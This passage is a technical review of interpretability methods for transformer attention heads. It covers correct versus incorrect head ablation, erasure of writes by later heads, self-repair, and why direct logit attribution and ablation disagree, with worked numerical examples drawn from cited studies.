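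If two heads write (1, 1) and (2, −2), their total is (3, −1). Removing the first head should leave (2, −2). Zeroing the first entry of the total instead leaves (0, −1), because it removes only part of each head's output.

To see how much this matters, Huang ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in both ways. The model had to complete a sequence of four words it had just seen, and Huang measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Across heads, the effects of the wrong and correct ablations had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap. Noise can't explain the disagreement in GPT-2 small, because the correct method ranked the heads almost identically on two separate halves of the examples (rank correlation 0.974).

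The correct method zeroes the head's 64 entries in the *input* to the output matrix. Huang's code tests that this changes only the chosen head's entries and that removing the intervention restores the original output. A further test is whether the block's output, before any normalization, changes by exactly $-p^h$. The wrong method fails this test, although its slices pass the additive check.

Ablating the right head still doesn't show what the head is for. Ablating the five heads with the largest effects lowered the correct word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 on new examples, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five. But the gap between their effect on copying and their effect on arithmetic was not clearly larger than the gap for random heads (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger run).

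In models that normalize the attention output, the place of the intervention also determines what happens to the other heads.

| Intervention | Effect on the layer's other heads |
|---|---|
| Subtract $w^h$ after the normalization | Their writes stay the same |
| Zero the head's entries in the input to the output matrix | Their writes change by the factor given above |
| Zero the whole attention output, before or after the normalization | Their writes disappear too |

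Subtracting $w^h$ shows what later layers would do without that vector. Zeroing the head's entries also accounts for how normalization would rescale the attention output without the head. Both methods are valid, but researchers should report which one they used.

Zero-ablating the whole attention block gives the same result before or after normalization, because RMSNorm leaves a zero vector unchanged. With mean ablation, the result depends on where the average is taken. If the block's output is (3, 4) on half of all inputs and (3, −4) on the other half, its average before normalization is (3, 0), which the model normalizes to (1, 0). Averaging after normalization gives (0.6, 0).

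### Designs that replace the plain sum

Some models from 2025 and 2026 change the residual stream itself. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams for each token instead of one. *mHC* (2025), from DeepSeek-AI, adds constraints that stabilize training. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses a modified version with four streams. Attention blocks and MLPs still read and produce vectors of ordinary width, as *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) notes.

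Let the rows of the matrix $X_l$ be the $n$ streams before block $l$. The block combines them into one input using weights $c_l$, distributes its output among them using weights $b_l$, and mixes the streams with a matrix $M_l$:

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + b_l\, F_l(c_l X_l).$$

A head still produces one vector $w$, but it adds a different multiple of $w$ to each stream. Later blocks then mix these multiples, so after block $L$ the streams contain

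$$(M_L \cdots M_{l+1}\, b_l)\, w .$$

The product in brackets is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each stream, and a researcher has to include them to measure how much of the write is present at a later point. *xHC* (2026) notes that unconstrained mixing can amplify or weaken signals over many layers. The constrained version requires every entry of $M$ to be nonnegative and every row and column to sum to one, so the $n$ numbers keep the same total.

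Suppose there are two streams and a head writes only to the first, so the streams hold the multiples (1, 0) of its write. If each later block keeps 80% of a stream in place and moves 20% to the other, the multiples become (0.8, 0.2) after one block and (0.68, 0.32) after two. The write would seem to fade if we looked only at the first stream, but the sum of the two streams still contains all of it. Ablating a whole stream, one of the interventions in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), also differs from ablating a head because each stream can contain parts of many heads' writes.

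Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi Team, replaces the running sum with a separate weighted average for each reader. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, layer $l$ receives

$$z_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding and the other $v_i$ are earlier layers' outputs. A softmax computes the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ by comparing a learned query for layer $l$ with normalized copies of those outputs.

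A head's write $w$ in layer $i$ therefore reaches layer $l$ as $\alpha_{l,i} w$. If $w$ has length 10, a layer with $\alpha_{l,i} = 0.4$ receives a vector of length 4, while a layer with $\alpha_{l,i} = 0.05$ receives one of length 0.5. The head has a separate projection share for each layer that reads its write, computed with $z_l$ as the total. Direct logit attribution requires the weights that form the vector the unembedding reads.

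Storing every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so some models use a block version. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adds outputs in the ordinary way over four transformer layers. Later layers then assign one weight to the whole sum, so all heads in those four layers get the same weight from a given later layer.

In both designs, the multiples of a head's write are exact for a recorded run, but they can change after an ablation. With Attention Residuals, removing a head changes its layer's output, which can change the weights that later layers give to every other source.

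## Erasure in a four-layer model: a write that later heads remove

Later blocks can only add to an ordinary residual stream, so they can't rescale a head's write, but they may add its negative. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a head in a four-layer model and found that other heads cancel almost all of its write two layers later. They call this erasure and define it in three steps: a component writes a vector, later components read and use the vector, and then an erasing component reads it and writes roughly its negative.

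Elhage and colleagues had speculated in 2021 that some components manage memory this way. They reasoned that a model computes far more numbers than its stream has room for. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, the MLPs have 36,864 neurons, and the heads' vectors before the output projection have 9,216 entries in all. These 46,080 numbers share a stream with 768 entries. If only the next few layers use a write, clearing it afterwards keeps it from interfering with what later layers add.

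A token's position is a plausible candidate for erasure, because early heads use it to find neighbouring tokens but it is of little use at the unembedding. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) finds that vectors at the final layer typically have no significant positional component, probably because position is no longer needed there. This is consistent with erasure, but the component would also look small if later writes were much larger. The identity of the current token is another candidate. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) finds that in OPT models, over 80% of the MLP neurons that detect particular tokens write against the token that activates them.

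*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can exactly erase a stored vector of length one from its residual stream, because an MLP can read the vector and write its negative. If the same layer also writes a new vector there, it overwrites the old one. But the proof constructs the weights by hand, so it doesn't show that training produces them.

### What DLA assumes about a write

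Direct logit attribution (DLA) applies the unembedding to a head's write as if the write would reach the end of the model intact. Suppose a head adds 2 to the difference between two logits, and a later head reads this write and adds −1.8. Their DLAs are 2 and −1.8, which still add up to the correct total of 0.2.

Removing the first head would lower the logit difference by only 0.2, because the second head would then have nothing to cancel. Interpreting either head's number alone is therefore misleading, since the first head would seem to strongly support the answer and the second to strongly oppose it.

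### Following one head's write

To measure how much of a write survives, Janiak and colleagues use the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

Here $b$ is the writing head's output, and $a$ is either the stream at a later point or another component's output. The projection share has the same dot product on top but divides by the squared length of the total, so it measures how much of the total a write supplies. The projection ratio measures how much of the write another vector contains. If a head writes (2, 0) and the stream is later (0.5, 7), the ratio is 0.25, which means that a quarter of the write is left. Its projection share of that stream is only 0.02. (One sentence in the paper swaps $a$ and $b$ for comparisons between components, but the reported percentages only make sense with the writing head as the reference.)

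The stream's ratio is the sum of the ratios of all the vectors in it. The write contributes 1, so if the stream's ratio is 0.12, the other vectors contribute −0.88 in total.

The model, GELU-4L, resembles a small GPT-2 and has a residual stream of 512 entries. Neel Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. Janiak and colleagues ran it on 300 random samples of its training data and computed the ratio for every component. The most interesting case was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero). The stream's ratio was close to 0 before this head wrote, rose to about 1 afterwards, and stayed there until the end of layer 1. After the attention block of layer 2, the median ratio had fallen to 0.12.

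Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently had negative ratios. In the median case, their combined output removed 90.7% of L0H2's write. The middle half of the cases ranged from 70.0% to 112.8%, so in at least a quarter of all cases the heads removed more than L0H2 had written, leaving a component in the opposite direction.

Two heads can write in opposite directions independently, so Janiak and colleagues tested whether the erasure depends on L0H2's output. They subtracted that output from the stream that the layer-2 heads use to compute their value vectors, and left everything else unchanged. The heads attended to the same tokens as before but could no longer copy L0H2's write from them. The stream's ratio after the attention block rose from 0.12 to 0.91, and the individual heads' ratios were close to zero. They estimate that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on L0H2's output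 reaching these value vectors. The ratio then fell in later layers, which suggests that components there also remove some of the write.

An attention head can erase a write at its own position only if it attends to that position or to others that hold a similar write. A write that hardly varies from token to token is therefore the easiest to erase, because the average of such writes over any set of positions is nearly the same vector as the write at each one.

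### What erasure does to the attributions

Janiak and colleagues then compared L0H2's DLA with that of its erasers. At every position of 30 random texts, they took the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens. An erasing head also writes output unrelated to L0H2, so they first isolated its response to L0H2 by running the model without L0H2's output in the stream and subtracting what the erasing head wrote in that run from what it normally writes.

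The DLA of L0H2 and the DLA of this response had a correlation of −0.702, with a fitted slope of −0.613. For each additional unit that L0H2 seems to add to the logit difference, the erasing heads remove about 0.61.

This is less than the 90.7% they remove from the vector. The two figures need not agree, because the projection ratio measures only the change along the write's direction, whereas a logit difference can depend on any direction. Suppose the write is (3, 1) and the erasers respond with (−3, 0). The ratio is −0.9, so by that measure a tenth of the write is left. But if the logit difference between two tokens depends only on the second entry, the erasers remove none of L0H2's contribution to it.

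### A head that always favours "bottom"

One of the paper's test prompts is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model's best guess for the next word is "bottom", with a logit 1.07 above that of "top", which makes it almost three times as likely. According to DLA, L0H2 favours "bottom" over "top", which would make sense after this prompt.

Janiak and colleagues replaced L0H2's input with unrelated text of the same length, using 300 samples. The head no longer had any information about cupboards, but its DLA still favoured "bottom" by about the same amount. They ran the same test on four other heads, each with the highest DLA on this prompt or on one of three others, and those heads' attributions changed greatly.

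To construct this example, they first looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output, and then wrote prompts that lead to those tokens. The other three prompts lead to "State", "Church" and the double underscore that begins many Python method names, and the results were the same. The four examples therefore show that DLA can mislead in this way, but not how often it does so on ordinary prompts.

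They conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test alone supports only the narrower conclusion that the head's contribution doesn't depend on the words in the prompt. A head that wrote the same vector on every text would give this result even if no later head erased anything. Its vector would favour "bottom" over "top" everywhere, much as a bias would. That would raise the logit difference here, but it wouldn't explain why the model prefers "bottom" after this sentence and not after another. The evidence that most of L0H2's write never reaches the output comes from the projection ratios and the blocked reading.

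### Constant writes and mean-centering

Four invented heads, each with a DLA of 2 on some prompt, illustrate the two problems separately. Two make the same contribution on every text, while the other two make contributions that vary and average zero. In each pair, later heads erase 90% of one head's write and leave the other's intact.

| Head's contribution | Erasers' response | DLA | Centered DLA | DLA plus response | Both corrections |
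|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant | −1.8 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Varying | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Varying | −1.8 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Mean-centering subtracts the head's average write before computing DLA. With $\bar w_i$ for the average write at position $i$ over many texts, the centered score is

$$\frac{u \cdot (w_i - \bar w_i)}{s},$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors and $s$ is the frozen scale. This takes care of constant writes. L0H2's DLA on the cupboard prompt was about the same as on unrelated text, so centering would have reduced it to almost nothing, and no one would have needed to know about the erasure. The averages should be taken separately for each position, because the replacement texts had the same number of tokens as the prompt. L0H2's write may therefore still vary with position. To keep the contributions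 adding up to the logit, one can collect the average writes of all heads in a separate term, as with the output bias.

Centering doesn't help when a write varies between texts and later heads erase it. In the last row of the table, the centered DLA is 2, but only 0.2 reaches the output. Replacing the head's input wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the DLA would change as it should for a head that uses the prompt. Here one has to sum the writer's DLA and the erasers' response. Adding the erasers' whole DLA would be wrong, because it includes everything else those heads write.

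The measured response also depends on the ablation method. Janiak and colleagues removed L0H2's write entirely. Mean ablation would have left a constant write in place, so the erasers would have shown no response.

Which part of a head's write counts as constant depends on the texts used for the average. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, centers DLA for a narrower purpose, to isolate the part of a head's contribution that depends on which example has which label. Each prompt contains four labelled examples of a rule and a new case for the model to label. Wang subtracts the head's average DLA over versions of the prompt with shuffled labels. This would remove a write that varied with the numbers in the examples but not with their labels, whereas subtracting an average over ordinary text would keep it.

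Janiak and colleagues recommend testing effects on varied prompts, especially ones with different correct next tokens. A head that always favours "bottom" over "top" gets a positive score when "bottom" is right and a negative one when "top" is right, so the scores cancel over a balanced set of prompts. Like centering, this removes constant contributions but not varying ones that later heads erase. They also recommend using activation patching alongside DLA, which accounts for the erased contributions too, because the erasing heads respond to the patched write.

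### Evidence from larger models

Janiak and colleagues caution that they studied one head in one small model. Later work on larger models has found many writes that oppose earlier ones, but most of these aren't erasure by heads.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Amplifying one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Unlike L0H2's write, which stays in the stream throughout layer 1, these contributions are opposed by the next layer. The opposition also comes mostly from MLPs, while the outputs of different attention blocks tend to point the same way.

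Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer proposes features and the next one rejects those that don't fit, although they don't test this. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a less selective cause in ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. The next MLP opposed the previous layer's write from a different token slightly more than it opposed the write at its own token. These MLPs shrink most directions they read because their activation function is slightly negative for negative inputs. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B further while phasing out these negative values, the average cosine between adjacent layers went from −0.18 to 0.02. Further training with the activation function unchanged left it at −0.17.

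They also found that the constant part of each layer's writes can hide opposition between layers. In Phi-3-mini, adjacent layers seemed to reinforce each other, but subtracting each layer's average write made the cosine between them negative. For example, suppose one layer writes (2, 1) on half of all tokens and (2, −1) on the other half, and the next layer writes (2, −1) and (2, 1) on the same tokens. The cosine is 0.6 on every token, but it becomes −1 after subtracting each layer's average, (2, 0).

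Early writes seem the most likely to be erased. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added writes at different depths of a model the size of GPT-2 small. A write added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction in the final stream, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. These results don't show whether heads or MLPs removed the rest. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* also warns that direct attribution is biased for heads in early layers. It offers a variant based on the tuned lens, which learns a map from each layer's stream to the final one. This map can account for what later layers usually do to a write, but it can't learn this from a write that never varies.

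In three Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, Wang identified "writers", heads that support the correct label, and "cancellers", heads that suppress it. Zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The ablations suggest that cancellers work against the writers without depending much on what they write, although most cancellers come after at least one writer and could read its output. If the cancellers were mainly erasing that output, the effects of removing each group would not add up. For example, if writers contribute 1 and erasers remove 0.9 of whatever they read, removing the writers lowers the total by 0.1 and removing the erasers raises it by 0.9. These effects sum to a rise of 0.8, but removing both groups lowers the total by 0.1. In Pythia-410M on one task, removing the writers lowered the log-probability difference between the labels by 0.25,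 removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. The joint effect was within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects in all six combinations of model and task.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, depends on earlier components because it attends to words that they already predict. But it computes its output from the earlier occurrence of the word, and that output opposes the prediction rather than the particular vectors that produced it.

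The closest parallel to L0H2 in a large model involves the enormous values that early MLPs write at a few tokens. Like L0H2's write, these values are nearly constant. Sun and colleagues list the blocks that cancel them near the end of the model, and several are attention blocks. In Qwen3 14B, the MLP in the seventh layer writes the values, and the attention block in the last of the 40 layers removes them. Sun and colleagues don't divide the removal among that block's heads, but at these tokens some of the heads must write very long vectors that mostly cancel what the MLP wrote 33 layers earlier.

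## Self-repair: why attribution and ablation disagree

DLA overstates a head's effect on the output when later heads erase what it wrote. DLA and ablation can also disagree when a write reaches the output intact, because other heads may write much the same thing after ablation removes it. The best-known examples of such heads are the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

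Ablating one head at a time doesn't reveal such backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads other than the three main name movers by the effect of ablating each one alone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. Ranking the heads by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94%.

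### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the DLA for the model's top prediction and the drop in that token's logit after resample ablation, with the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements.

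For most layers and prompts, ablation gave a smaller number than attribution. One would expect the opposite, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and can also disrupt later layers. The two measures correlated well only in late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer and recomputed the DLA of every layer after it. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

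Over all prompts, compensation was most predictable for attention layer 23, whose DLA explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer with a DLA of 2 would lower the logit by only about 0.6. When early layers were ablated, much of the compensation came from attention, but at layer 23 nearly all of it came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the token's logit.

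Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups form because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so compensation can arise without it, though dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that tolerate such losses.

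### Measuring repair for single heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit when all later components respond to the ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and its replacement output has none. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

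The paper uses "direct effect" to mean direct logit attribution (DLA) with the final normalization scale frozen, so any change in that scale counts as self-repair. It wouldn't count if the direct effect were measured with the normalization recomputed.

The definition also gives the same number for two quite different responses to the ablation. In the table, a later component either starts to help or stops opposing.

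| | Backup | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Head's direct effect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Later component before ablation | 0 | −0.3 |
| Later component after ablation | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total before and after | 0.5, then 0.3 | 0.2, then 0 |
| Self-repair | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B separately and averaged the results over 1 million tokens of the Pile, the model's training data. Many heads showed partial repair, including heads in the last layer, which have no head or MLP after them because Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel. Rushing and Nanda also found repair in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For the comparison across models, they used the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest, because most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens.

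The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the logit somewhat. The amount of repair also varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was often large but did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit. On some tokens the repair exceeded the direct effect, so removing a head that favoured the correct token raised that token's logit. The results for single heads were as noisy as those McGrath and colleagues got from whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had expected them to be cleaner.

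### Where the repair comes from

The final normalization causes some of the repair, because removing a write that points along the stream enlarges the remaining contributions. Even a 2% increase in scale adds 0.2 to a gap of 10 logits. Rushing and Nanda point out that selecting tokens with a high direct effect strengthens this effect, because other components probably favour the same token there.

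Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They divided the repair from normalization by the direct effect at each token, clipped the ratios to between 0 and 100%, and averaged them. Without clipping, a few tokens with tiny direct effects would dominate the average. But with clipping, an average of 30% could mean that normalization repairs all of the direct effect on three tokens out of ten and none on the other seven. They acknowledge this and call the figure directional rather than precise.

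The paper also describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If all sources together repaired 60% of a head's direct effect and normalization repaired 30%, normalization would account for half of the self-repair.

More of the repair comes from neurons that stop erasing. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in each of four models and examined the neurons in the last MLP. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that contributed most to the repair made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, that neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation.

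The neurons that contributed most to the repair differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Choosing the top neurons separately for each token also makes the repair look more concentrated than it is. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the last MLP changed by small amounts that partly cancelled, so the few largest increases can add up to more than the whole layer's repair.

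### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The amount of self-repair from normalization depends partly on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda compared three kinds of ablation on head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, a head they chose because it shows the effect well. On the head's top 2% of tokens, the normalization scale shrank in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

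These percentages measure how often the scale shrank, not by how much. For some heads, zero ablation also changed the scale more than the other two did. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three changed it about equally. Zero-ablating another last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. Only normalization comes after that head, so it must have caused the rise.

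Rushing and Nanda therefore advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to freeze the normalization scale while ablating. They also suggest path patching. Freezing the scale removes the self-repair that normalization causes, but the result then no longer shows what the model would output without the head.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, identify another difference between the methods. They gave models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in a single detail, and asked for a verdict. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the statement being tested and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing the activation with $v$ gives a "dose" of

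$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to the partner's value.

Suppose the activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, and we ablate the neuron on the true statement. If the average over many statements is 4, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 and removes the neuron's information about which statement it is. Resample ablation gives a dose of −1 if the donor has an activation of 3, and 1 if the donor has an activation of 5, in which case nothing changes. Zero ablation gives a dose of −4, which does far more than remove the information because it moves the neuron well past its value on the false statement.

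The dose also varies between pairs. If another pair's activations are 4.5 and 4.3, mean ablation gives a dose of −4 on the statement with the higher activation. Some of the variation in repair between prompts may therefore come from the ablation itself.

### Backups that switch on, or opposition that lets up

Ahmad and colleagues used doses to study how later components compensate. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the true-or-false verdict. They set these neurons to different doses and measured the contributions of 81 later neurons and other directions in the weights. If a component switches on only when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. If it responds in proportion to the signal, its contribution should follow a straight line:

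$$E = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda .$$

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so their support for the verdict grew as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in contributions at intermediate doses, depending on the model.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components oppose the signal all along, and that ablation removes this opposition rather than switching anything on. In GPT-2 small, they could test ten heads from the indirect object circuit, and seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes.

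A negative slope doesn't mean that a component works against the answer in the original run. With $\text{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.5$, a component contributes nothing at a dose of 1, 0.5 at a dose of 0, and 1 at a dose of −1, as a backup head would. The straight lines are therefore better evidence against a sudden switch than against backups. The main results also come from a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions because they raise or lower words related to truth.

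Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Rushing and Nanda measured the correct token's own logit, while Ahmad and colleagues measured a difference between logits, which a change of scale usually affects less. Ahmad and colleagues also replaced activations with those from a similar statement, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

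*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. It removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and copy-suppression heads opposed the prediction less, until they barely opposed it. Another test removed the retrieval heads' writes only from the inputs of selected backup heads. This hardly changed the backup heads' contributions, so the loss of those writes from their own input doesn't alone explain their response. Components between the retrieval and backup heads may pass the change on.

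Rushing and Nanda suggest that backups could arise because each layer tends to reduce the error left in the prediction that the stream holds so far. If one head doesn't correct an error, a later head with the same ability can. They report that GPT-2 small's backup name movers also move names on ordinary text, and that they start doing so on the indirect object task when given the stream that the name movers read. In GPT-2 medium, adding three times head 21.1's output to its own input made the head's direct effect smaller, as if the error had already been corrected. But induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to get repaired, so the idea can't cover all heads.

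### Heads that write signs

In some recent models, DLA and ablation disagree almost completely about particular heads. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied solutions in which a model computes a 4 × 4 determinant or integrates by parts correctly except for one wrong plus or minus sign. They replayed each solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, the amount by which its logit exceeded the right sign's. Then they computed each head's DLA for this lead and zeroed selected heads.

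The table shows the heads where attribution and ablation disagree most. The last column gives the results of a repeat ablation, which used the same problems for Phi-4 and new ones for Gemma-3-27B.

| Model and task | Head | DLA | Change in lead after ablation | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, determinants | 36.33 | +2.89 | −0.46 | +0.01 |
| Phi-4, integration | 36.33 | +3.99 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
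| Gemma-3-27B, integration | 60.5 | about 0 | −1.01 | −0.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | 60.4 | −0.01 | +1.36 | +0.51 |

Head 36.33 had the largest DLA of any head in the five models tested, and its DLA was also larger than that of any MLP layer in Phi-4. Zeroing the head would have lowered the lead on determinants by 2.89 if nothing had compensated, but the lead fell by at most 0.46.

Normalization alone probably can't explain this. The typical lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, so removing the head would have had to shorten the stream by about 14% to make up the difference. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a last-layer head in Pythia-160M shortened the stream by around 5%. Later heads or MLPs therefore probably did most of the repair in Phi-4, but Agarwal and colleagues did not trace which ones. They did find that Phi-4 spreads the job of writing the sign over many layers. Replacing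 the outputs of the 15 MLP layers with the highest DLA by their averages lowered the lead on determinants by only 1.34. (Mean ablation wouldn't remove a constant push toward minus.)

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Gemma's heads act only indirectly, through later MLPs. This is possible, but Gemma 3 also normalizes the attention output, and DLA computed from the heads' outputs before that step can be far too small. They checked that the heads' scores add up to the score of the whole attention layer, but the scores would add up whether they were computed before or after normalization, so the check doesn't rule out this error.

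The ablation results don't depend on how one computes DLA, and they show that these heads affect the sign, but their influence was limited. Zeroing all the heads labelled as pushing the wrong sign lowered the lead on new integration problems by 0.80 and changed the sign in 5 of 73 cases. The same heads had little effect on new determinant problems.

The researchers also used DLA to choose which heads to test. They zeroed only five heads in Gemma, chosen by a ranking whose values they admit are near zero. Other heads with a DLA near zero might matter more.

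Agarwal and colleagues also ablated MLP layers, and found that removing five at once often did far more damage than removing any one of them. They infer that the remaining layers compensate when only one is missing, but five layers that contribute independently would also do more damage together. On integration problems in Llama-3.3-70B, removing the two most important layers separately lowered the lead by 3.46 and 2.62, and removing all five together lowered it by 7.09, so simple addition could explain the result. The evidence for compensation is stronger on determinants in Qwen-2.5-72B, where the two most important layers lowered the lead by only 0.46 and 0.42. The five separate effects can therefore add up to at most 2.14, which is less than the joint effect of 2.52.

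### Two readings of a fully repaired head

If a head has a large DLA but ablating it changes nothing, Rushing and Nanda ask whether the head is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether the component responsible for the output is the one that produced it or the one that would have compensated if the first were ablated.

The answer depends on what the later components did in the original run. The table extends the earlier example to full repair. In the backup case, a later component contributes 0 before the ablation and 0.5 after it. In the opposition case, it contributes −0.5 before and 0 after.

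| Question | Measure | Backup | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the head's own write add to the logit? | DLA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What do the head and the later component add together? | Sum of their DLAs | 0.5 | 0 |
| How far does the logit fall without the head? | Ablating the head | 0 | 0 |
| How far does it fall without both? | Ablating both | 0.5 | 0 |

In the backup case, the head supplied the 0.5, so it belongs in an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Someone shrinking the model could still delete the head, provided the backup stays. In the opposition case, the head's contribution never reached the output, so it is reasonable to call the head unimportant for this logit. DLA and ablation of the head give the same pair of numbers in both cases, so one also has to examine the later component to tell them apart.

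In a third case, the head does contribute to the logit, but removing it causes normalization to enlarge the other components' contributions, even though what they write doesn't change.

Partial repair causes fewer problems when a researcher only wants to know which heads matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually have much larger effects than the rest. If one head has a direct effect of 5 and the next has 0.5, the first still ranks higher after losing 70% of its effect to repair. But some heads are repaired more than others, so repair can reorder heads with similar effects, and a fully repaired head drops out of the ranking.

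Patching can reveal a head that ablation misses, because it tests whether the head can change the answer, not just whether the model can do without the head's output. Suppose a backup head is active only when there is no name in the stream. If a name mover that favours "Mary" by 2 is zeroed, the backup supplies the 2 and the logit difference stays the same. If its output is instead replaced with one that favours "John" by 2, the backup stays inactive because a name is present, and the difference changes by 4.

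Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, therefore used both tests on Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and they measured how the count changed the model's preference between two answer words. When the Bs came first, zeroing a single head removed 91% of the effect, and patching in that head's average output from prompts with the other count reproduced 97% of it. When the Cs came first, it took 12 heads to remove 66% and reproduce 76%.

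They also proved that if a set's summed DLA differs from the effects of removing and patching it by at most $\varepsilon$, then DLA predicts both effects to within $\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ isn't guaranteed to be small, and measuring it takes the same interventions that DLA is meant to avoid. Li and colleagues used DLA only to narrow the candidates from 384 heads to 192. They then tested those heads one at a time, kept 48, and built up sets of at most 12 by testing them jointly. Joint testing can detect a backup whose effect appears only when other heads are gone, but only if the backup survives the first two steps. The first step could drop a head whose DLA barely differs between the two counts, and the second could drop a backup that has no effect on its own.

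## Splitting a head's attribution by source position: retrieval heads and CLIP

Direct logit attribution (DLA) gives a head one number for each token it might favour. Because the head's write is a sum over the positions it attends to, this number divides further:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h(t) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ij}\; u_t \cdot W_O v_j}{s}.$$

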